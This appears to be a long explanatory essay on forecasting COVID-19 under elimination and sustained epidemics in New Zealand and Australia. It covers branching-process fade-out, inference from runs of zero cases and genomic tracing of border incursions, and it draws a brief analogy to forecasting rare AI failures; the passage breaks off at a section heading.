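# Forecasting COVID-19 under Elimination and in Sustained Epidemics, and What It Implies for Forecasting Rare AI Failures

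## Elimination, sustained epidemics and the forecasting question

During 2020 and 2021, New Zealand and most of Australia kept COVID-19 at or near zero for months at a time. Most other countries had sustained epidemics, in which cases rose and fell but the virus never stopped spreading. In *The role of the mathematical sciences in supporting the COVID-19 response*, McCaw and Plank (2023) looked back on advising the Australian and New Zealand governments and concluded that so little infection had "required a different set of modelling tools" from those used elsewhere. They wrote from experience and did not run the two sets of tools side by side. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a different tool.

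### Elimination, suppression and mitigation

Elimination means that a territory has no sustained local transmission, although infected travellers may still arrive. Under suppression, some virus circulates, and the government tries to keep case numbers low and stop them rising. Under mitigation, the government accepts higher case numbers as long as hospitals can cope. Trauer, Marais and colleagues (2021), in *Time for a clear national COVID‐19 strategy*, gave each strategy its own measure of success: no locally acquired cases for elimination, a curve of new local cases that does not rise for suppression, and hospital and intensive care occupancy within capacity for mitigation. Forecasters therefore need to predict a different quantity for each strategy.

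Baker, Wilson and Blakely (2020) noted in *Elimination could be the optimal response strategy for covid-19* that no internationally agreed definition of elimination existed, and proposed one with three parts. A country must have no new community infections for a set period, such as 28 days after the last known case went into isolation. It must also have a surveillance system that tests enough people to find an outbreak reasonably quickly. Infected travellers in supervised quarantine do not affect its elimination status. The surveillance requirement is important for forecasting because a country that tests nobody also reports zero cases, so a run of zeros is not enough to establish elimination.

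Governments used the names loosely. New Zealand announced an elimination strategy. Australia also aimed for zero community transmission but usually called its approach "aggressive suppression", as Baker and colleagues point out. Only the boundary between elimination and suppression seems to be sharp. *Pandemic response strategies and threshold phenomena* argues that elimination is a true threshold, because with no cases outside isolation nobody is left to pass the virus on, whereas suppression and mitigation lie on a continuum.

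### The epidemic in New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand closed its border to everyone but returning citizens and residents on 19 March 2020. It ordered people to stay at home from 25 March, when it had 315 reported cases, and from 9 April it put every arrival into government-run quarantine for 14 days. *Early intervention is the key to success in COVID-19 control* (Binny, Baker and colleagues, 2021) dates the last case of that first outbreak to 22 May. The government declared elimination on 8 June, after 17 days without a new case.

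Two more community outbreaks, in August 2020 and February 2021, ended under renewed restrictions. On 17 August 2021, after more than 100 days without community transmission by the Ministry of Health's count, a case of the more transmissible Delta variant appeared. By then the country had confirmed about 3,000 cases, or 0.06 per cent of the population. An immediate national lockdown slowed Delta but did not eliminate it. *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework* (Vattiato, Lustig and colleagues, 2023) reports roughly 9,000 cases over the next four months, mostly in Auckland. By early December 90 per cent of eligible people had two vaccine doses, and the government formally gave up elimination. In *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned judged that elimination was by then "no longer feasible". The Omicron variant began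 to spread widely in February 2022.

Australia took a similar course, state by state. It stopped nearly all travel in March 2020 and quarantined arrivals in hotels, but from June the virus spread through the state of Victoria in a second wave that peaked in August at over 700 cases a day. Lockdowns ended that wave by October. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) counts 874 reported cases nationwide from 1 October 2020 to 1 June 2021, fewer than four a day. Victoria alone had 1,955 cases in a single day at the peak of the Delta wave later in 2021. Australian governments lifted their quarantine rules between November 2021 and March 2022 as vaccination spread, with Western Australia the last to do so. Omicron brought several large waves during 2022.

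### The reproduction number and ascertainment

The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each current case infects, given present behaviour and immunity. An epidemic grows when R is above one and shrinks when it is below one. In New Zealand's first outbreak, R was about 1.8 before the lockdown and 0.35 during it, according to the estimates Binny and colleagues used. R does not measure how much infection there is. Trauer and colleagues observe that a country can have an R of one with five, ten or 50 new cases a day.

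Modellers commonly estimate R with the renewal equation, which in its daily form is

E(Cₜ) = Rₜ × (w₁Cₜ₋₁ + w₂Cₜ₋₂ + w₃Cₜ₋₃ + …)

Here Cₜ is the number of cases on day t, E(Cₜ) is its expected value, and each weight w is the share of onward cases that appear after that many days. Suppose the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the previous three days, most recent first, had 12, 8 and 4 cases. The bracket comes to 8, so 12 cases today would suggest an R of 1.5. If every recent count is zero, including today's, the bracket is also zero and the equation holds for any R.

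Binny and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem as New Zealand eased its lockdown. Daily case counts were too low to estimate the reproduction number reliably, so the team assumed values of 0.95, 1.7 and 2.4 for three successively looser levels of restriction. Australian researchers instead developed transmission potential, the reproduction number to expect if the virus were spreading in the general population. They could estimate it from people's behaviour even when there were no cases.

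Imported cases also complicate estimates of R, and they make up a larger share of the total when local transmission is low. *Model-free estimation of COVID-19 transmission dynamics from a complete outbreak* counts 1,499 cases in New Zealand's first wave, 575 of them in people who had recently travelled overseas. *A Primer on Inference and Prediction With Epidemic Renewal Models* (Steyn, Parag and colleagues, 2025) fitted two models to this outbreak. The simpler one treated every case as a local infection and estimated that R peaked at 6.8. The other separated travellers from local cases, allowed for noise in reporting, and estimated a peak of 1.6. Most of the difference comes from how the models treated travellers.

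Ascertainment is the share of real infections that testing finds and authorities report. It is always incomplete. For their Delta projections, Vattiato and colleagues assumed that testing would find 45 per cent of symptomatic infections and no asymptomatic ones. A constant share has little effect on an estimate of R, because it reduces both sides of the renewal equation by the same proportion. A changing share can be mistaken for growth or decline in infections. Forecasters can often work around this when there are thousands of cases a day, though not always well. When reported cases are near zero, an entire outbreak may be undetected.

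### Forecasts, scenario projections and three kinds of model

A forecast gives probabilities for what will happen, while a scenario projection describes what would happen if stated assumptions held. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* describes this as the difference between unconditional and conditional predictions, and notes that projections do not usually come with a probability that their conditions will be met. Moss and colleagues made forecasts for 1 to 28 days ahead. Vattiato and colleagues simulated a whole year under several policies, each with its own trigger for tightening restrictions.

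Researchers can check a forecast against the observed data, but *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* warns that scenario projections are much harder to assess fairly in this way. If the government never adopts the policy in a scenario, there is no outcome to compare with the projection. McCaw and Plank add that journalists, and at times decision-makers, mistook scenario results for absolute predictions, although the results were mainly useful for comparing policies.

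Three kinds of model recur in this work. In a branching process, each case independently infects a random number of others. A modeller runs the simulation thousands of times from the same starting cases, and by chance the chain of infection dies out in some runs and grows in others. A compartmental model moves a population between states such as susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. Its simplest form is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same curve, but modellers can add randomness. A purely statistical model extends patterns in past case counts without representing how infection spreads. Monash University built one for the Australian forecasts and fitted it to case counts from around the world.

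### What officials asked

When cases were near zero, officials mostly wanted to know about events that might or might not occur. In May and June 2020, New Zealand's government wanted the probability that the virus was gone. Later, when an unexplained case appeared, it needed to know how far the virus had already spread. After one such case in Auckland on 11 August 2020, modellers estimated that 10 to 50 people were already infected, and the city went into restrictions at once. The outbreak ended after 179 confirmed cases. In November 2020, they estimated 4 to 20 infections around another case, which genome sequencing had linked to a quarantine hotel. That cluster stopped at six cases. McCaw and Plank say the estimate and new evidence on contact tracing helped to avoid a lockdown.

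Officials also asked whether arriving travellers would start an outbreak. In 2021 New Zealand was considering quarantine-free travel with Australia, where infection was so rare that visitors posed minimal danger. While setting up a model, the researchers noticed a risk that nobody had been considering. The plan would free hotel quarantine rooms for travellers from countries with far more infection, which could raise the risk of the virus leaking from quarantine.

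In Victoria, the urgent question was when restrictions could end. The state government tied each step in easing them to a 14-day average of daily cases. Through September and October 2020, the Australian forecasters reported the probability of reaching each threshold by each date.

Once Omicron had spread, governments began to ask about quantities. Moss and colleagues recall that every state and territory wanted to know when the epidemic would peak, because so many people were ill or isolating that food supplies were disrupted. Governments also wanted to know how high the peak would be and how many hospital beds would be filled. New Zealand's health boards received projections of the same quantities.

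### Four meanings of "different tools"

The Australian record complicates McCaw and Plank's claim. From July 2020 to March 2022, the national forecasts used the same three kinds of model, both during long periods with zero cases and during the first Omicron wave. The teams revised these models constantly, for instance to include vaccination. The team with the branching process model then left because it was short of staff, not because cases had become too numerous for its method. Compartmental and statistical models supplied the forecasts for the rest of 2022. Steyn and colleagues likewise applied one family of methods to New Zealand's data from 2020, when policymakers wanted to know whether the virus was gone, and from 2024, when they were allocating health resources.

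So the question needs splitting, because "different tools" can refer to any of four things.

- The model. With a handful of cases, chance decides a great deal, and McCaw and Plank found deterministic models less useful in New Zealand in 2020 and 2021. Around June 2022 the New Zealand group did switch from its branching process to a deterministic model. It kept a similar underlying structure, and the new model was cheaper to run and easier to calibrate.
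- The input data. Case counts carry little information when they are all zero, so forecasters may need surveys of behaviour, genome sequences or infection rates among travellers.
- The quantity forecast. This may be the probability that an outbreak has ended or will begin, or it may be a number of cases or beds. It can change while the model stays put: the Victorian threshold probabilities came from the same simulated case curves as the ordinary weekly forecasts.
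- The score. Someone who predicts zero every day of a quiet spell will nearly always be right, and will have given no warning of the next outbreak. Moss and colleagues ranked their models on days with at least one reported case, which were only about 53 per cent of all observations.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. For example, near-zero transmission might require new data and a new scoring method but little change to the model.

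Forecasting failures of AI systems raises a similar problem. Some failures are common enough to count. For example, a developer can ask a chatbot thousands of questions and record how often it invents a fact. The gravest failures, which could kill many people, have few or no recorded cases. A count of zero could mean that the failure is very rare or that nobody has tested the conditions that cause it. Health officials in a country with no reported infections face much the same kind of uncertainty. However, the renewal equation works because every infection comes from an earlier one, and many AI failures do not arise from earlier failures. How much of the epidemic reasoning applies to AI failures is therefore an open question, and the answer could again differ for the model, the data, the quantity and the score.

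## What theory says about small case numbers

Theory is most useful for understanding the model, one of the four things that "different tools" can mean. It shows how much an outbreak's course depends on chance when cases are few, and roughly how many cases it takes for chance to average out. Most of the calculations are short enough to give in full.

### How many people one case infects

The effective reproduction number R is only an average, and the number of people each COVID-19 case infects varies widely. A few people infect many others, which epidemiologists call superspreading. In *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2*, McKee, Yu and colleagues (2024) pooled published records of 9,883 infected people whose contacts had been traced, nearly all of them in 2020. Two thirds infected nobody and 17 per cent infected one person. Only 3 per cent infected more than five, but one fitness instructor in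 Hong Kong infected 101.

The standard model of how many people each case infects comes from a 2005 paper by James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues. *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic* (Wegehaupt, Endo and Vassall, 2023) credits that paper with introducing the dispersion parameter k. In the model, each person with the virus has their own expected number of infections, which depends on things like how much virus they shed and how many people they meet. This expected number follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, with mean R and a spread set by k. The number of people they actually infect follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events, with their expected number as its mean.

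Together the two layers give a negative binomial distribution with mean R and variance R + R²/k. The chance that a case infects nobody is (1 + R/k)^(−k). When k is very large, everyone is equally infectious and only the Poisson layer is left. When k is small, most chains of infection end immediately and a few cases keep the epidemic going.

McKee and colleagues estimated k at 0.27, which implies that the most infectious 17 per cent of cases caused 80 per cent of infections. Their confidence interval (0.25 to 0.28) understates the uncertainty in k. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (Endo and colleagues, 2020) had put it at about 0.1. Wegehaupt and colleagues found estimates from 0.04 to 2.97 in 28 studies, 93 per cent of which gave values below one. k is hard to estimate partly because the last case in each recorded chain may have infected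 nobody or may have infected people whom the investigators never found. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* reports that leaving these final cases out raises estimates of k about tenfold. A value of 0.3 is reasonable for a worked example, but k is uncertain enough that other values need checking too.

### The fade-out probability

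Let q be the fade-out probability, the chance that a branching process started by one case eventually dies out. If that case infects X people, each of them starts a separate chain, and the process dies out only if all X chains do. The chains are independent and each dies out with probability q, so all X die out with probability q^X. Since X is random, q must equal the average of q^X.

Mathematicians have a standard function for averages of this kind, the generating function, defined as g(s) = the average of s^X. For the negative binomial distribution it is

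g(s) = (1 + (R/k)(1 − s))^(−k)

and so the fade-out probability satisfies

q = (1 + (R/k)(1 − q))^(−k)

The value q = 1 always solves this equation. If R is one or less, it is the only solution and every chain ends. If R is above one, there is also a smaller solution, which is the correct one because of how the chance that the chain has ended grows with each generation. A generation is everyone infected by the previous group of cases. The chance that the chain is over after one generation is g(0), the chance that the first case infects nobody. After two generations it is g(g(0)), and so on. These values start low, rise, and level off at the first solution they reach.

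With R = 1.5 and k = 0.3, the chance that a chain started by one case has ended is 0.58 after one generation, 0.71 after two and 0.77 after three, and it levels off at q ≈ 0.83. So about five chains in six die out, even though each case infects 1.5 people on average. An outbreak that starts with several independent cases ends only if every chain dies out. The chance of that is q¹⁰, or about 0.16, for ten cases and q⁵⁰, or about 0.0001, for fifty.

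The result depends heavily on how unevenly people infect others. The table keeps R at 1.5 and changes only k.

| Spread of infections | One case infects nobody | One case fades out | Ten cases fade out | Fifty cases fade out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| k = 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| k = 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.02 | below 0.00001 |
| Even (Poisson) | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.0002 | below 0.00001 |

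If transmission is spread evenly across cases, ten cases are almost certain to start an epidemic. If k is 0.1, as Endo and colleagues estimated, the chance is about one in two. An official who knew R exactly but not k could therefore say little about whether ten cases will start an epidemic. R also matters, especially when it is close to one. At R = 1.1 and k = 0.3, even fifty cases fade out about one time in nine.

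### Where a deterministic model goes wrong

A simple deterministic model with R = 1.5 multiplies cases by 1.5 in each generation. It predicts growth whether an outbreak starts with one case, ten or fifty, and the three curves differ only in height. Starting from one case, it predicts 58 cases in the tenth generation.

The branching process gives the same average, but hardly any single outbreak is close to it. By the tenth generation, 83 per cent of the chains have died out, and the remaining 17 per cent average about 340 cases. *Epidemics with general generation interval distributions* (2009) concludes that if an epidemic does happen, it will probably grow sooner than the deterministic equations predict, so a government that plans by those equations may act too late and too weakly. The mismatch shrinks as the number of initial cases rises.

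Deterministic models have a different fault when R is below one, which is that cases never reach zero. Suppose an outbreak has 100 cases and a lockdown brings R down to 0.35, as New Zealand's did. Ten generations later, a deterministic model still has 0.003 of a case. If the government then lifts restrictions and R returns to 1.5, the model is back to 100 cases after 26 more generations, or about four months if a generation takes five days. In the branching process, the chance that anyone is still infected after those ten generations is below 0.3 per cent, and if nobody is, the outbreak is over. Ecologists call this the atto-fox problem, after a model in which a fox population recovers from 10⁻¹⁸ of a fox.

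This is why a model for elimination has to be able to reach zero. In *Probability of elimination for COVID-19 in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Binny, Hendy and colleagues (2020) used a branching process to estimate how likely it was that the virus had gone.

### How many cases are enough

In *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, Hartfield and Alizon (2013) asked how many people must be infected before an outbreak is very unlikely to fade out by chance. For a population with k = 1, which they treat as homogeneous, the fade-out probability for I cases is (1/R)^I. The threshold is therefore of the order of 1/log(R), and the chance of fade-out drops below 1 per cent at about 5/log(R) cases, which is 12 cases for R = 1.5. They say thresholds tend to lie between 5 and 20 cases unless R is close to one.

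Superspreading raises the number of cases needed to bring the chance of fade-out below 1 per cent, from 12 to 26 when k = 0.3. Hartfield and Alizon accounted for uneven spread with a fitted formula, which seems to underestimate the threshold. For the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore, where R was about 1.63 and k about 0.16, they put the threshold at about 27 infections, using a 0.1 per cent chance of fade-out as the cut-off. Solving the fade-out equation directly with those values gives 54. Both figures are far below the hundreds of thousands of susceptible people a population needs to sustain an epidemic once it has started.

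The threshold is a number of infections, but officials see only reported cases. If testing finds a share p of infections, the threshold in reported cases is p times the threshold in infections. With 40 per cent ascertainment, ten reported cases mean about 25 infections. At R = 1.5 and k = 0.3, the chance of fade-out is then about 1 per cent, compared with 16 per cent if the ten reported cases were the only infections.

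Even above the threshold, a deterministic forecast can be inaccurate, because fade-out is only the most extreme effect of chance. With R = 1.5 and k = 0.3, the standard deviation of the next generation, as a share of its mean, is 2/√n for n current cases. That is 63 per cent for ten cases, 20 per cent for a hundred and 2 per cent for ten thousand. The effect of early chance also persists, because a large first generation tends to produce a large second one, and over many generations the figure settles at about 3.5/√n. An outbreak that begins with fifty cases will almost certainly not fade out, but chance alone gives its later size a standard deviation of about half the mean. Reducing that to 10 per cent takes about 1,200 initial cases.

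The number of cases at which a deterministic model becomes adequate depends on what is being forecast. A few dozen may be enough to predict that an epidemic will happen. Predicting its size next month takes hundreds or thousands of cases and also requires knowing R.

Chance early in an epidemic also affects when it peaks. In *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models*, Morris, Maclean and Black (2023) simulated an epidemic starting from one infected person in a population of a million. In the runs that took off, the deterministic curve captured the growth rate and the shape of the peak well, but not its timing, because some runs by luck spent much longer at low numbers before they began to grow steadily. With R = 1.5 and five days per generation, early luck that doubles the size of an outbreak brings its peak forward by about eight and a half days, even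 though the epidemic may by then involve hundreds of thousands of people.

### What makes forecasts uncertain at low counts

With few cases, most of the uncertainty comes from chance, and superspreading adds to it. Better data can reduce it only so far. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* (Drake, 2005) studied outbreaks in which control measures hold R below one, and assumed that the forecaster knows every parameter exactly. Even so, the standard deviation of the final outbreak size exceeds its mean unless R is below about 0.41. New Zealand's lockdown value of 0.35 is only just under that limit, and Drake's model leaves out superspreading. With superspreading added at k = 0.3, the standard deviation for an outbreak from a single case exceeds the mean even at New Zealand's value.

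Drake also modelled outbreaks that grow freely until an intervention starts. In both examples, the standard deviation of outbreak size was larger than the mean, and it grew relative to the mean as the intervention was delayed longer. He concluded that early warning systems should not concentrate on outbreak size and should also predict other things, such as when a disease will emerge. He was arguing for a change in what is forecast, whereas the fade-out formula concerns the model. Predicting timing also has limits, given what Morris and colleagues found about the timing of peaks.

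Importation is the other large source of uncertainty. Each infected traveller who gets past quarantine starts a new chain, and at R = 1.5 and k = 0.3 that chain has about a one in six chance of becoming an epidemic. Six such leaks, over however many months, carry about a two in three chance of at least one epidemic. Binny and colleagues included this in their New Zealand model, where closing the border reduced the number of separate chains but did not change the reproduction number. A forecaster in a country with no local cases therefore needs to know the rate of leaks, which local case data can't provide. In a country with 5,000 new infections a day, a few imported cases make almost no difference.

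### What makes forecasts uncertain at high counts

With thousands of cases, chance averages out and errors in the model's inputs become the main source of forecast error. If the true R is 10 per cent higher than the forecaster believes, the true count will be 61 per cent above the forecast after five generations, or about 25 days. Over the same period, chance produces an error of only about 10 per cent in an outbreak that starts from 1,000 cases, but about 100 per cent in one that starts from ten. On these assumptions, the two sources of error are about equal when an outbreak starts from 30 cases.

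R changes for several reasons during a large epidemic. One is immunity. Britton and Pardoux (2018), in *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community*, give an equation for the share z of initially susceptible people who are eventually infected in a major epidemic:

1 − z = e^(−R₀(1 − v)z)

Here v is the share of the population that is immune at the start, and R₀ is the reproduction number if nobody were immune. With R₀ = 2, the epidemic infects 51 per cent of the whole population if 20 per cent are immune at the start, and 36 per cent if 30 per cent are. A ten-point error in estimating prior immunity, which would be easy to make after a wave with incomplete testing, therefore changes the total by 15 points. In a city of a million people, chance has almost no effect on that total once the epidemic has taken off.

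Behaviour changes too, as people react to news of the epidemic and governments respond to hospital numbers. The share of infections that testing finds may change at the same time. If it falls from 40 per cent one week to 30 per cent the next, infections can grow by a third while the reported count stays flat.

All of these problems also occur in small outbreaks. Drake notes that in the 2003 SARS outbreak, the average delay between a patient's first symptoms and isolation in hospital fell from about six days to two by the fourth week. R was therefore changing while case numbers were still small. A forecaster can hardly measure such a change from a few cases, since even a hundred cases, followed for one generation, allow R to be estimated only to within about 20 per cent. When case numbers are low, chance would make forecasts uncertain even if R were known, and it also makes R hard to measure.

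### Two models or one

Everyone in this literature agrees that a purely deterministic model fails when case numbers are near zero, but they disagree about whether this calls for a separate model.

Part of the case for separate models is the argument McCaw and Plank made from experience. In *Regional factors determine the feasibility of an elimination strategy*, Adu-Boahen, Day and colleagues (2026), who include Plank, state as a general rule that when few people are infectious, a branching process or a random simulation of individuals is normally preferable, because only such a model can reach zero and stay there. They still use a deterministic model to study elimination. Infected travellers keep arriving in their model, so the virus would keep coming back in reality too, and they interpret a value such as 0.2 infected people as an average over long spells of zero broken by short outbreaks.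 They accept that the model would be unsuitable if there were no imported cases. It would also be of little use to an official who wanted to know whether there is an outbreak this week, because it only gives an average over quiet spells and outbreaks.

The other position starts from the mathematics. A random compartmental model, in which people move between states one at a time and by chance, covers an epidemic from the first case to the last. Britton and Pardoux prove that while few people are infected, the model behaves like a branching process, because two infectious people are very unlikely to meet the same susceptible person. They also prove that if a fixed proportion of the population is infected at the start, the random proportions approach the solution of the deterministic equations as the population grows. This large-number limit does not cover the beginning of an outbreak, because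 the deterministic model needs a positive fraction of infected people to start from, and an outbreak may die out before it gets that far. Barbour and Reinert (2013), in *Approximating the epidemic curve*, likewise derive the early branching and the later, nearly deterministic course from the same underlying structure.

The branching process and the deterministic model are both approximations to the random compartmental model. In its simplest form, the branching process lets an outbreak grow for ever because it never runs out of people to infect. This makes little difference while infections are a small share of the population. In a country of five million, 50,000 infections use up 1 per cent of the population and lower R by about 1 per cent. Between about a thousand cases and some tens of thousands of infections, the two models give much the same answer.

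That overlap lets researchers combine the two. Morris and colleagues solve the deterministic equations once, then shift the curve earlier or later by a random amount calculated from the branching process. *A hybrid framework for compartmental models enabling simulation-based inference* (Germano, Zarebski and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation that switches methods as it runs. Each compartment follows smooth equations while it is above its threshold. Below the threshold, it holds a whole number of people and changes by random jumps, so it can reach zero. The proportions of runs that faded out early, died out after one epidemic and kept going were about the same as in an exact random simulation. The size of the peak varied less than in the exact simulation, but the relative difference was small.

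They also used the method to forecast 150 days ahead from 100 days of simulated, noisy infection counts. The same model produced both a forecast of prevalence, which is typically of interest in a sustained epidemic, and a daily probability that the pathogen had gone, which is typically of interest under elimination. Adding an intervention that cut transmission by 30 per cent substantially raised the probability of elimination.

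The second position is right about the mathematics. The theory doesn't require separate models for New Zealand and Britain, and the number of infections matters more than the country's strategy. A country with a sustained epidemic can also pass through very low counts. *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* describes how measles can die out by chance in small, isolated populations during the deep troughs between epidemics, even when R is above one.

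The main practical reason for using two models is to save computation. An exact random simulation has to process every infection and recovery separately, which Germano and colleagues call infeasible for most realistic populations. A deterministic model runs almost instantly and is far easier to fit to data. The New Zealand group gave lower computational demands as one of its reasons for switching models in 2022. A team with limited staff may sensibly keep two simple models, as long as it knows roughly when to switch between them.

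### What the theory leaves open

All of these results assume that the forecaster knows R and k, or at least that they stay constant. In practice, forecasters estimate R from late and incomplete reports, and usually take k from other countries or earlier outbreaks. There is also little reason to expect k to stay the same when a government bans large gatherings, where many superspreading events happen. Drake describes his limits as the best precision attainable in theory, which no actual forecast will match.

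Theory also cannot rank forecasters. A correct branching process with a poor guess at the rate of quarantine leaks may do worse than a crude statistical model, and a deterministic model with good data on behaviour may do well even at counts where its assumptions are doubtful. A forecast from ten cases should be wide and put substantial probability on zero, but we have to check a forecaster's record to see whether their forecasts were wide by the right amount. The Australian forecasts, which covered zero, low and high counts, allow a direct check.

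## What can be inferred when no cases are reported

For months at a time, forecasters in New Zealand and Australia had no local cases to work from. Officials still needed to know whether the virus was gone and how fast it would spread if it came back. New Zealand's modellers estimated the probability of elimination, using the length of time without reported cases as evidence. Australian modellers estimated transmission potential from data on people's behaviour.

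### How much a run of zeros proves

A quiet spell is good evidence of elimination only if testing would probably have found a surviving chain of infection. Let p be the probability of elimination as judged before the quiet spell, and let u be the chance that a surviving chain stays unseen throughout it. If the virus has gone, there will be no cases to report, leaving aside late reports and infected travellers. Bayes' rule then gives

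P(eliminated, given no cases) = p / (p + (1 − p)u)

With even prior odds, p is 0.5 and the formula reduces to 1/(1 + u). The probability of elimination is then 0.95 if u, the chance that a surviving chain stays unseen, is 5 per cent, and 0.82 if u is 22 per cent. The result also depends on the prior. Someone who was already 90 per cent sure of elimination would reach 0.98 even with u at 22 per cent, while someone who started at 20 per cent would reach only 0.83 with u at 5 per cent.

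The value of u depends on chain size and testing. Suppose a chain contains n infections old enough to be detected, and testing finds each one independently with probability a. Then u = (1 − a)^n. At 40 per cent detection, u is 0.22 for three infections and 0.05 for six. At 20 per cent detection, u reaches 0.05 at about fourteen infections.

Infections in the same chain are not detected independently, because people who infect each other often have similar access to testing. Suppose half of all hidden chains are in communities where testing finds 40 per cent of infections, and half are where it finds 10 per cent. For a chain of six infections, u, the probability that none is detected, then averages 0.29, and with even prior odds the probability of elimination is 0.78. Using the average detection rate of 25 per cent for every chain would give 0.85. In their 2020 study of elimination, Binny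 and colleagues warned that an undetected outbreak was more likely in communities with poorer access to health care and testing, including Māori and Pacific peoples.

### Simulating hidden chains

That study counted the virus as eliminated once no active case could lead to further community transmission. The team simulated a branching process 1,000 times, using case data up to 28 May 2020, and continued each run to 31 July. Infected people passed the virus on at a rate that depended on the restrictions in force. Testing found a fixed share of the people who developed symptoms, and their cases entered the official count after a random delay. Because the simulation also tracked the infections that testing missed, the team could calculate how often the virus had been eliminated after a given number of days without a reported case.

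The probability of elimination reached 95 per cent after two to three weeks without reported cases. It took 10 days in the optimistic scenario, where testing found 75 per cent of people with symptoms and the later, looser restrictions still worked moderately well. It took 22 days in the pessimistic scenario, where testing found 20 per cent of people with symptoms and the looser restrictions did little.

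The prior probability of elimination comes from the simulation and didn't have to be chosen separately. With R at 0.35 during lockdown, most undetected chains of transmission in the model die out before the period without reported cases begins. If lockdown reduced transmission less in some communities than in the country as a whole, this prior overstates the chance of elimination.

Binny and colleagues also varied their assumptions one at a time. Raising the average time between one infection and the next from five days to eight lengthened the required period without reported cases from 12 days to 22, the same effect as cutting detection from 75 to 20 per cent. Varying the assumed strength of the looser restrictions changed this period by at most three days. They also compared their results with those of a similar study by Wilson and colleagues, which used a different simulation model and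 required 27 to 33 days. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the detection rate.

### The 95 per cent figure in Cabinet

On 8 June 2020, New Zealand's Cabinet considered the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Review of COVID-19 Alert Level 2* (2020), which proposed ending nearly all domestic restrictions that night. The Director-General of Health had earlier advised waiting until at least 26 June, 28 days or two transmission cycles after the last major easing (RNZ, *Covid-19 documents*, 2020). The Cabinet paper gave three reasons for moving 18 days sooner: a long run of days without cases, surveillance testing that had found no hidden infections, and new modelling that put the probability of elimination at 95 per cent or more. The modellers had calculated that probability from the run of days without cases, so the paper counted the same evidence twice.

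The Treasury estimated that output was 10 to 15 per cent below normal under the existing restrictions and would be 5 to 10 per cent below under the lighter ones. With a difference of five percentage points, waiting another 18 days would have cost about a quarter of one per cent of a year's output.

The number of days without new cases depended on which date was used for the last case. The Cabinet paper counted 14 days by 5 June, because the last case was reported on 22 May. In *NZ hits a 95% chance of eliminating coronavirus*, Plank, James and colleagues counted 20 days by 4 June, because they dated the same case to 15 May, when doctors first suspected it. Shaun Hendy, one of the modellers, told the NZ Herald that the 95 per cent figure came from the pessimistic scenario and was "not the absolute nail in the coffin". That scenario required 22 days, which New Zealand reached on 6 June if counting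 from 15 May, but would not have reached until 13 June if counting from 22 May. Cabinet met on 8 June, which was too early on either count by the 27 to 33 days that Wilson and colleagues gave.

The Cabinet paper also said that testing rates were at their lowest since early to mid-April, and suggested that low case numbers might be making people less willing to get tested. The simulation assumed a constant detection rate, but if detection was falling, each further day without cases was weaker evidence than the one before. However, a symptom-reporting survey showed little illness, and tests of people without symptoms had found no cases.

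### A surviving chain or a new arrival

On 11 August 2020, after 102 days without recorded community transmission, four people in Auckland tested positive. If their infections descended from the first wave, the virus had still been in the country in June. The June estimate covered only infections already in the country, so it could still have been right if the virus had crossed the border again.

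Genome sequencing can help tell these apart. The virus mutates as it spreads, so cases from the same recent chain have nearly identical genomes. Geoghegan, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Genomics to Track Coronavirus Disease Outbreaks, New Zealand*, obtained genomes for 140 of the outbreak's 179 cases. No two differed by more than five single-letter changes, suggesting a single introduction. The team found no link to genomes from New Zealand's first wave. The closest relatives came from South Africa, England and Switzerland, all sampled that August. They dated the first transmission within the outbreak to between 22 July and 13 August. Modelling in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID 19 Resurgence Second Review of Alert Levels* (2020) similarly suggested that the first person in the outbreak caught the virus in the last week of July.

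This evidence has gaps. *Genomic epidemiology reveals transmission patterns and dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* covered 649 of about 1,500 first-wave cases, so a surviving chain could have descended from an unsequenced case. A recent date for the first transmission within the outbreak doesn't rule out an older chain either, because the sampled cases would still share a recent ancestor if the virus had spent weeks passing from each person to just one other. The Auckland genomes matched none from travellers in quarantine, but only 42 per cent of infected travellers had enough viral material for sequencing. Geoghegan and colleagues called their search for the outbreak's origin inconclusive.

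Even so, a new arrival is the much more likely explanation. A chain of transmission lasting 102 days would have spanned about twenty generations, and so included at least twenty infections. If detections are independent, the chance of missing all twenty is about 1 per cent when each infection has a 20 per cent chance of being detected, and about 1 in 27,000 when that chance is 40 per cent. New Zealand also had almost no domestic restrictions from June, so any remaining chain would probably have either died out or grown large enough to notice.

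Other outbreaks support the same conclusion. *Real-Time Genomics for Tracking Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Border Incursions* (Douglas, Geoghegan and colleagues, 2021) lists 13 community outbreaks in New Zealand between the first elimination and April 2021, and traces eleven to quarantine facilities, airline or airport workers, and a cargo ship. In October 2020, for example, a border worker tested positive with a lineage new to New Zealand, which made a surviving local chain unlikely. Australian officials later found a reportedly matching virus in a crew member of a ship on which an infected mariner in New Zealand had worked. The sources of the August 2020 outbreak and another in February 2021 remain unknown.

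Transmission chains could still go unseen for some time. *Genomic epidemiology of Delta SARS-CoV-2 during transition from elimination to suppression* reports that numerous lineages in the 2021 Delta outbreak disappeared from the sequenced cases for several weeks and then reappeared. Infection was widespread by then and contact tracers could not follow every chain, so the comparison with June 2020 is loose. But the outbreak shows that several weeks without a detected case can be too short to conclude that a chain has ended.

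### Late and missing reports

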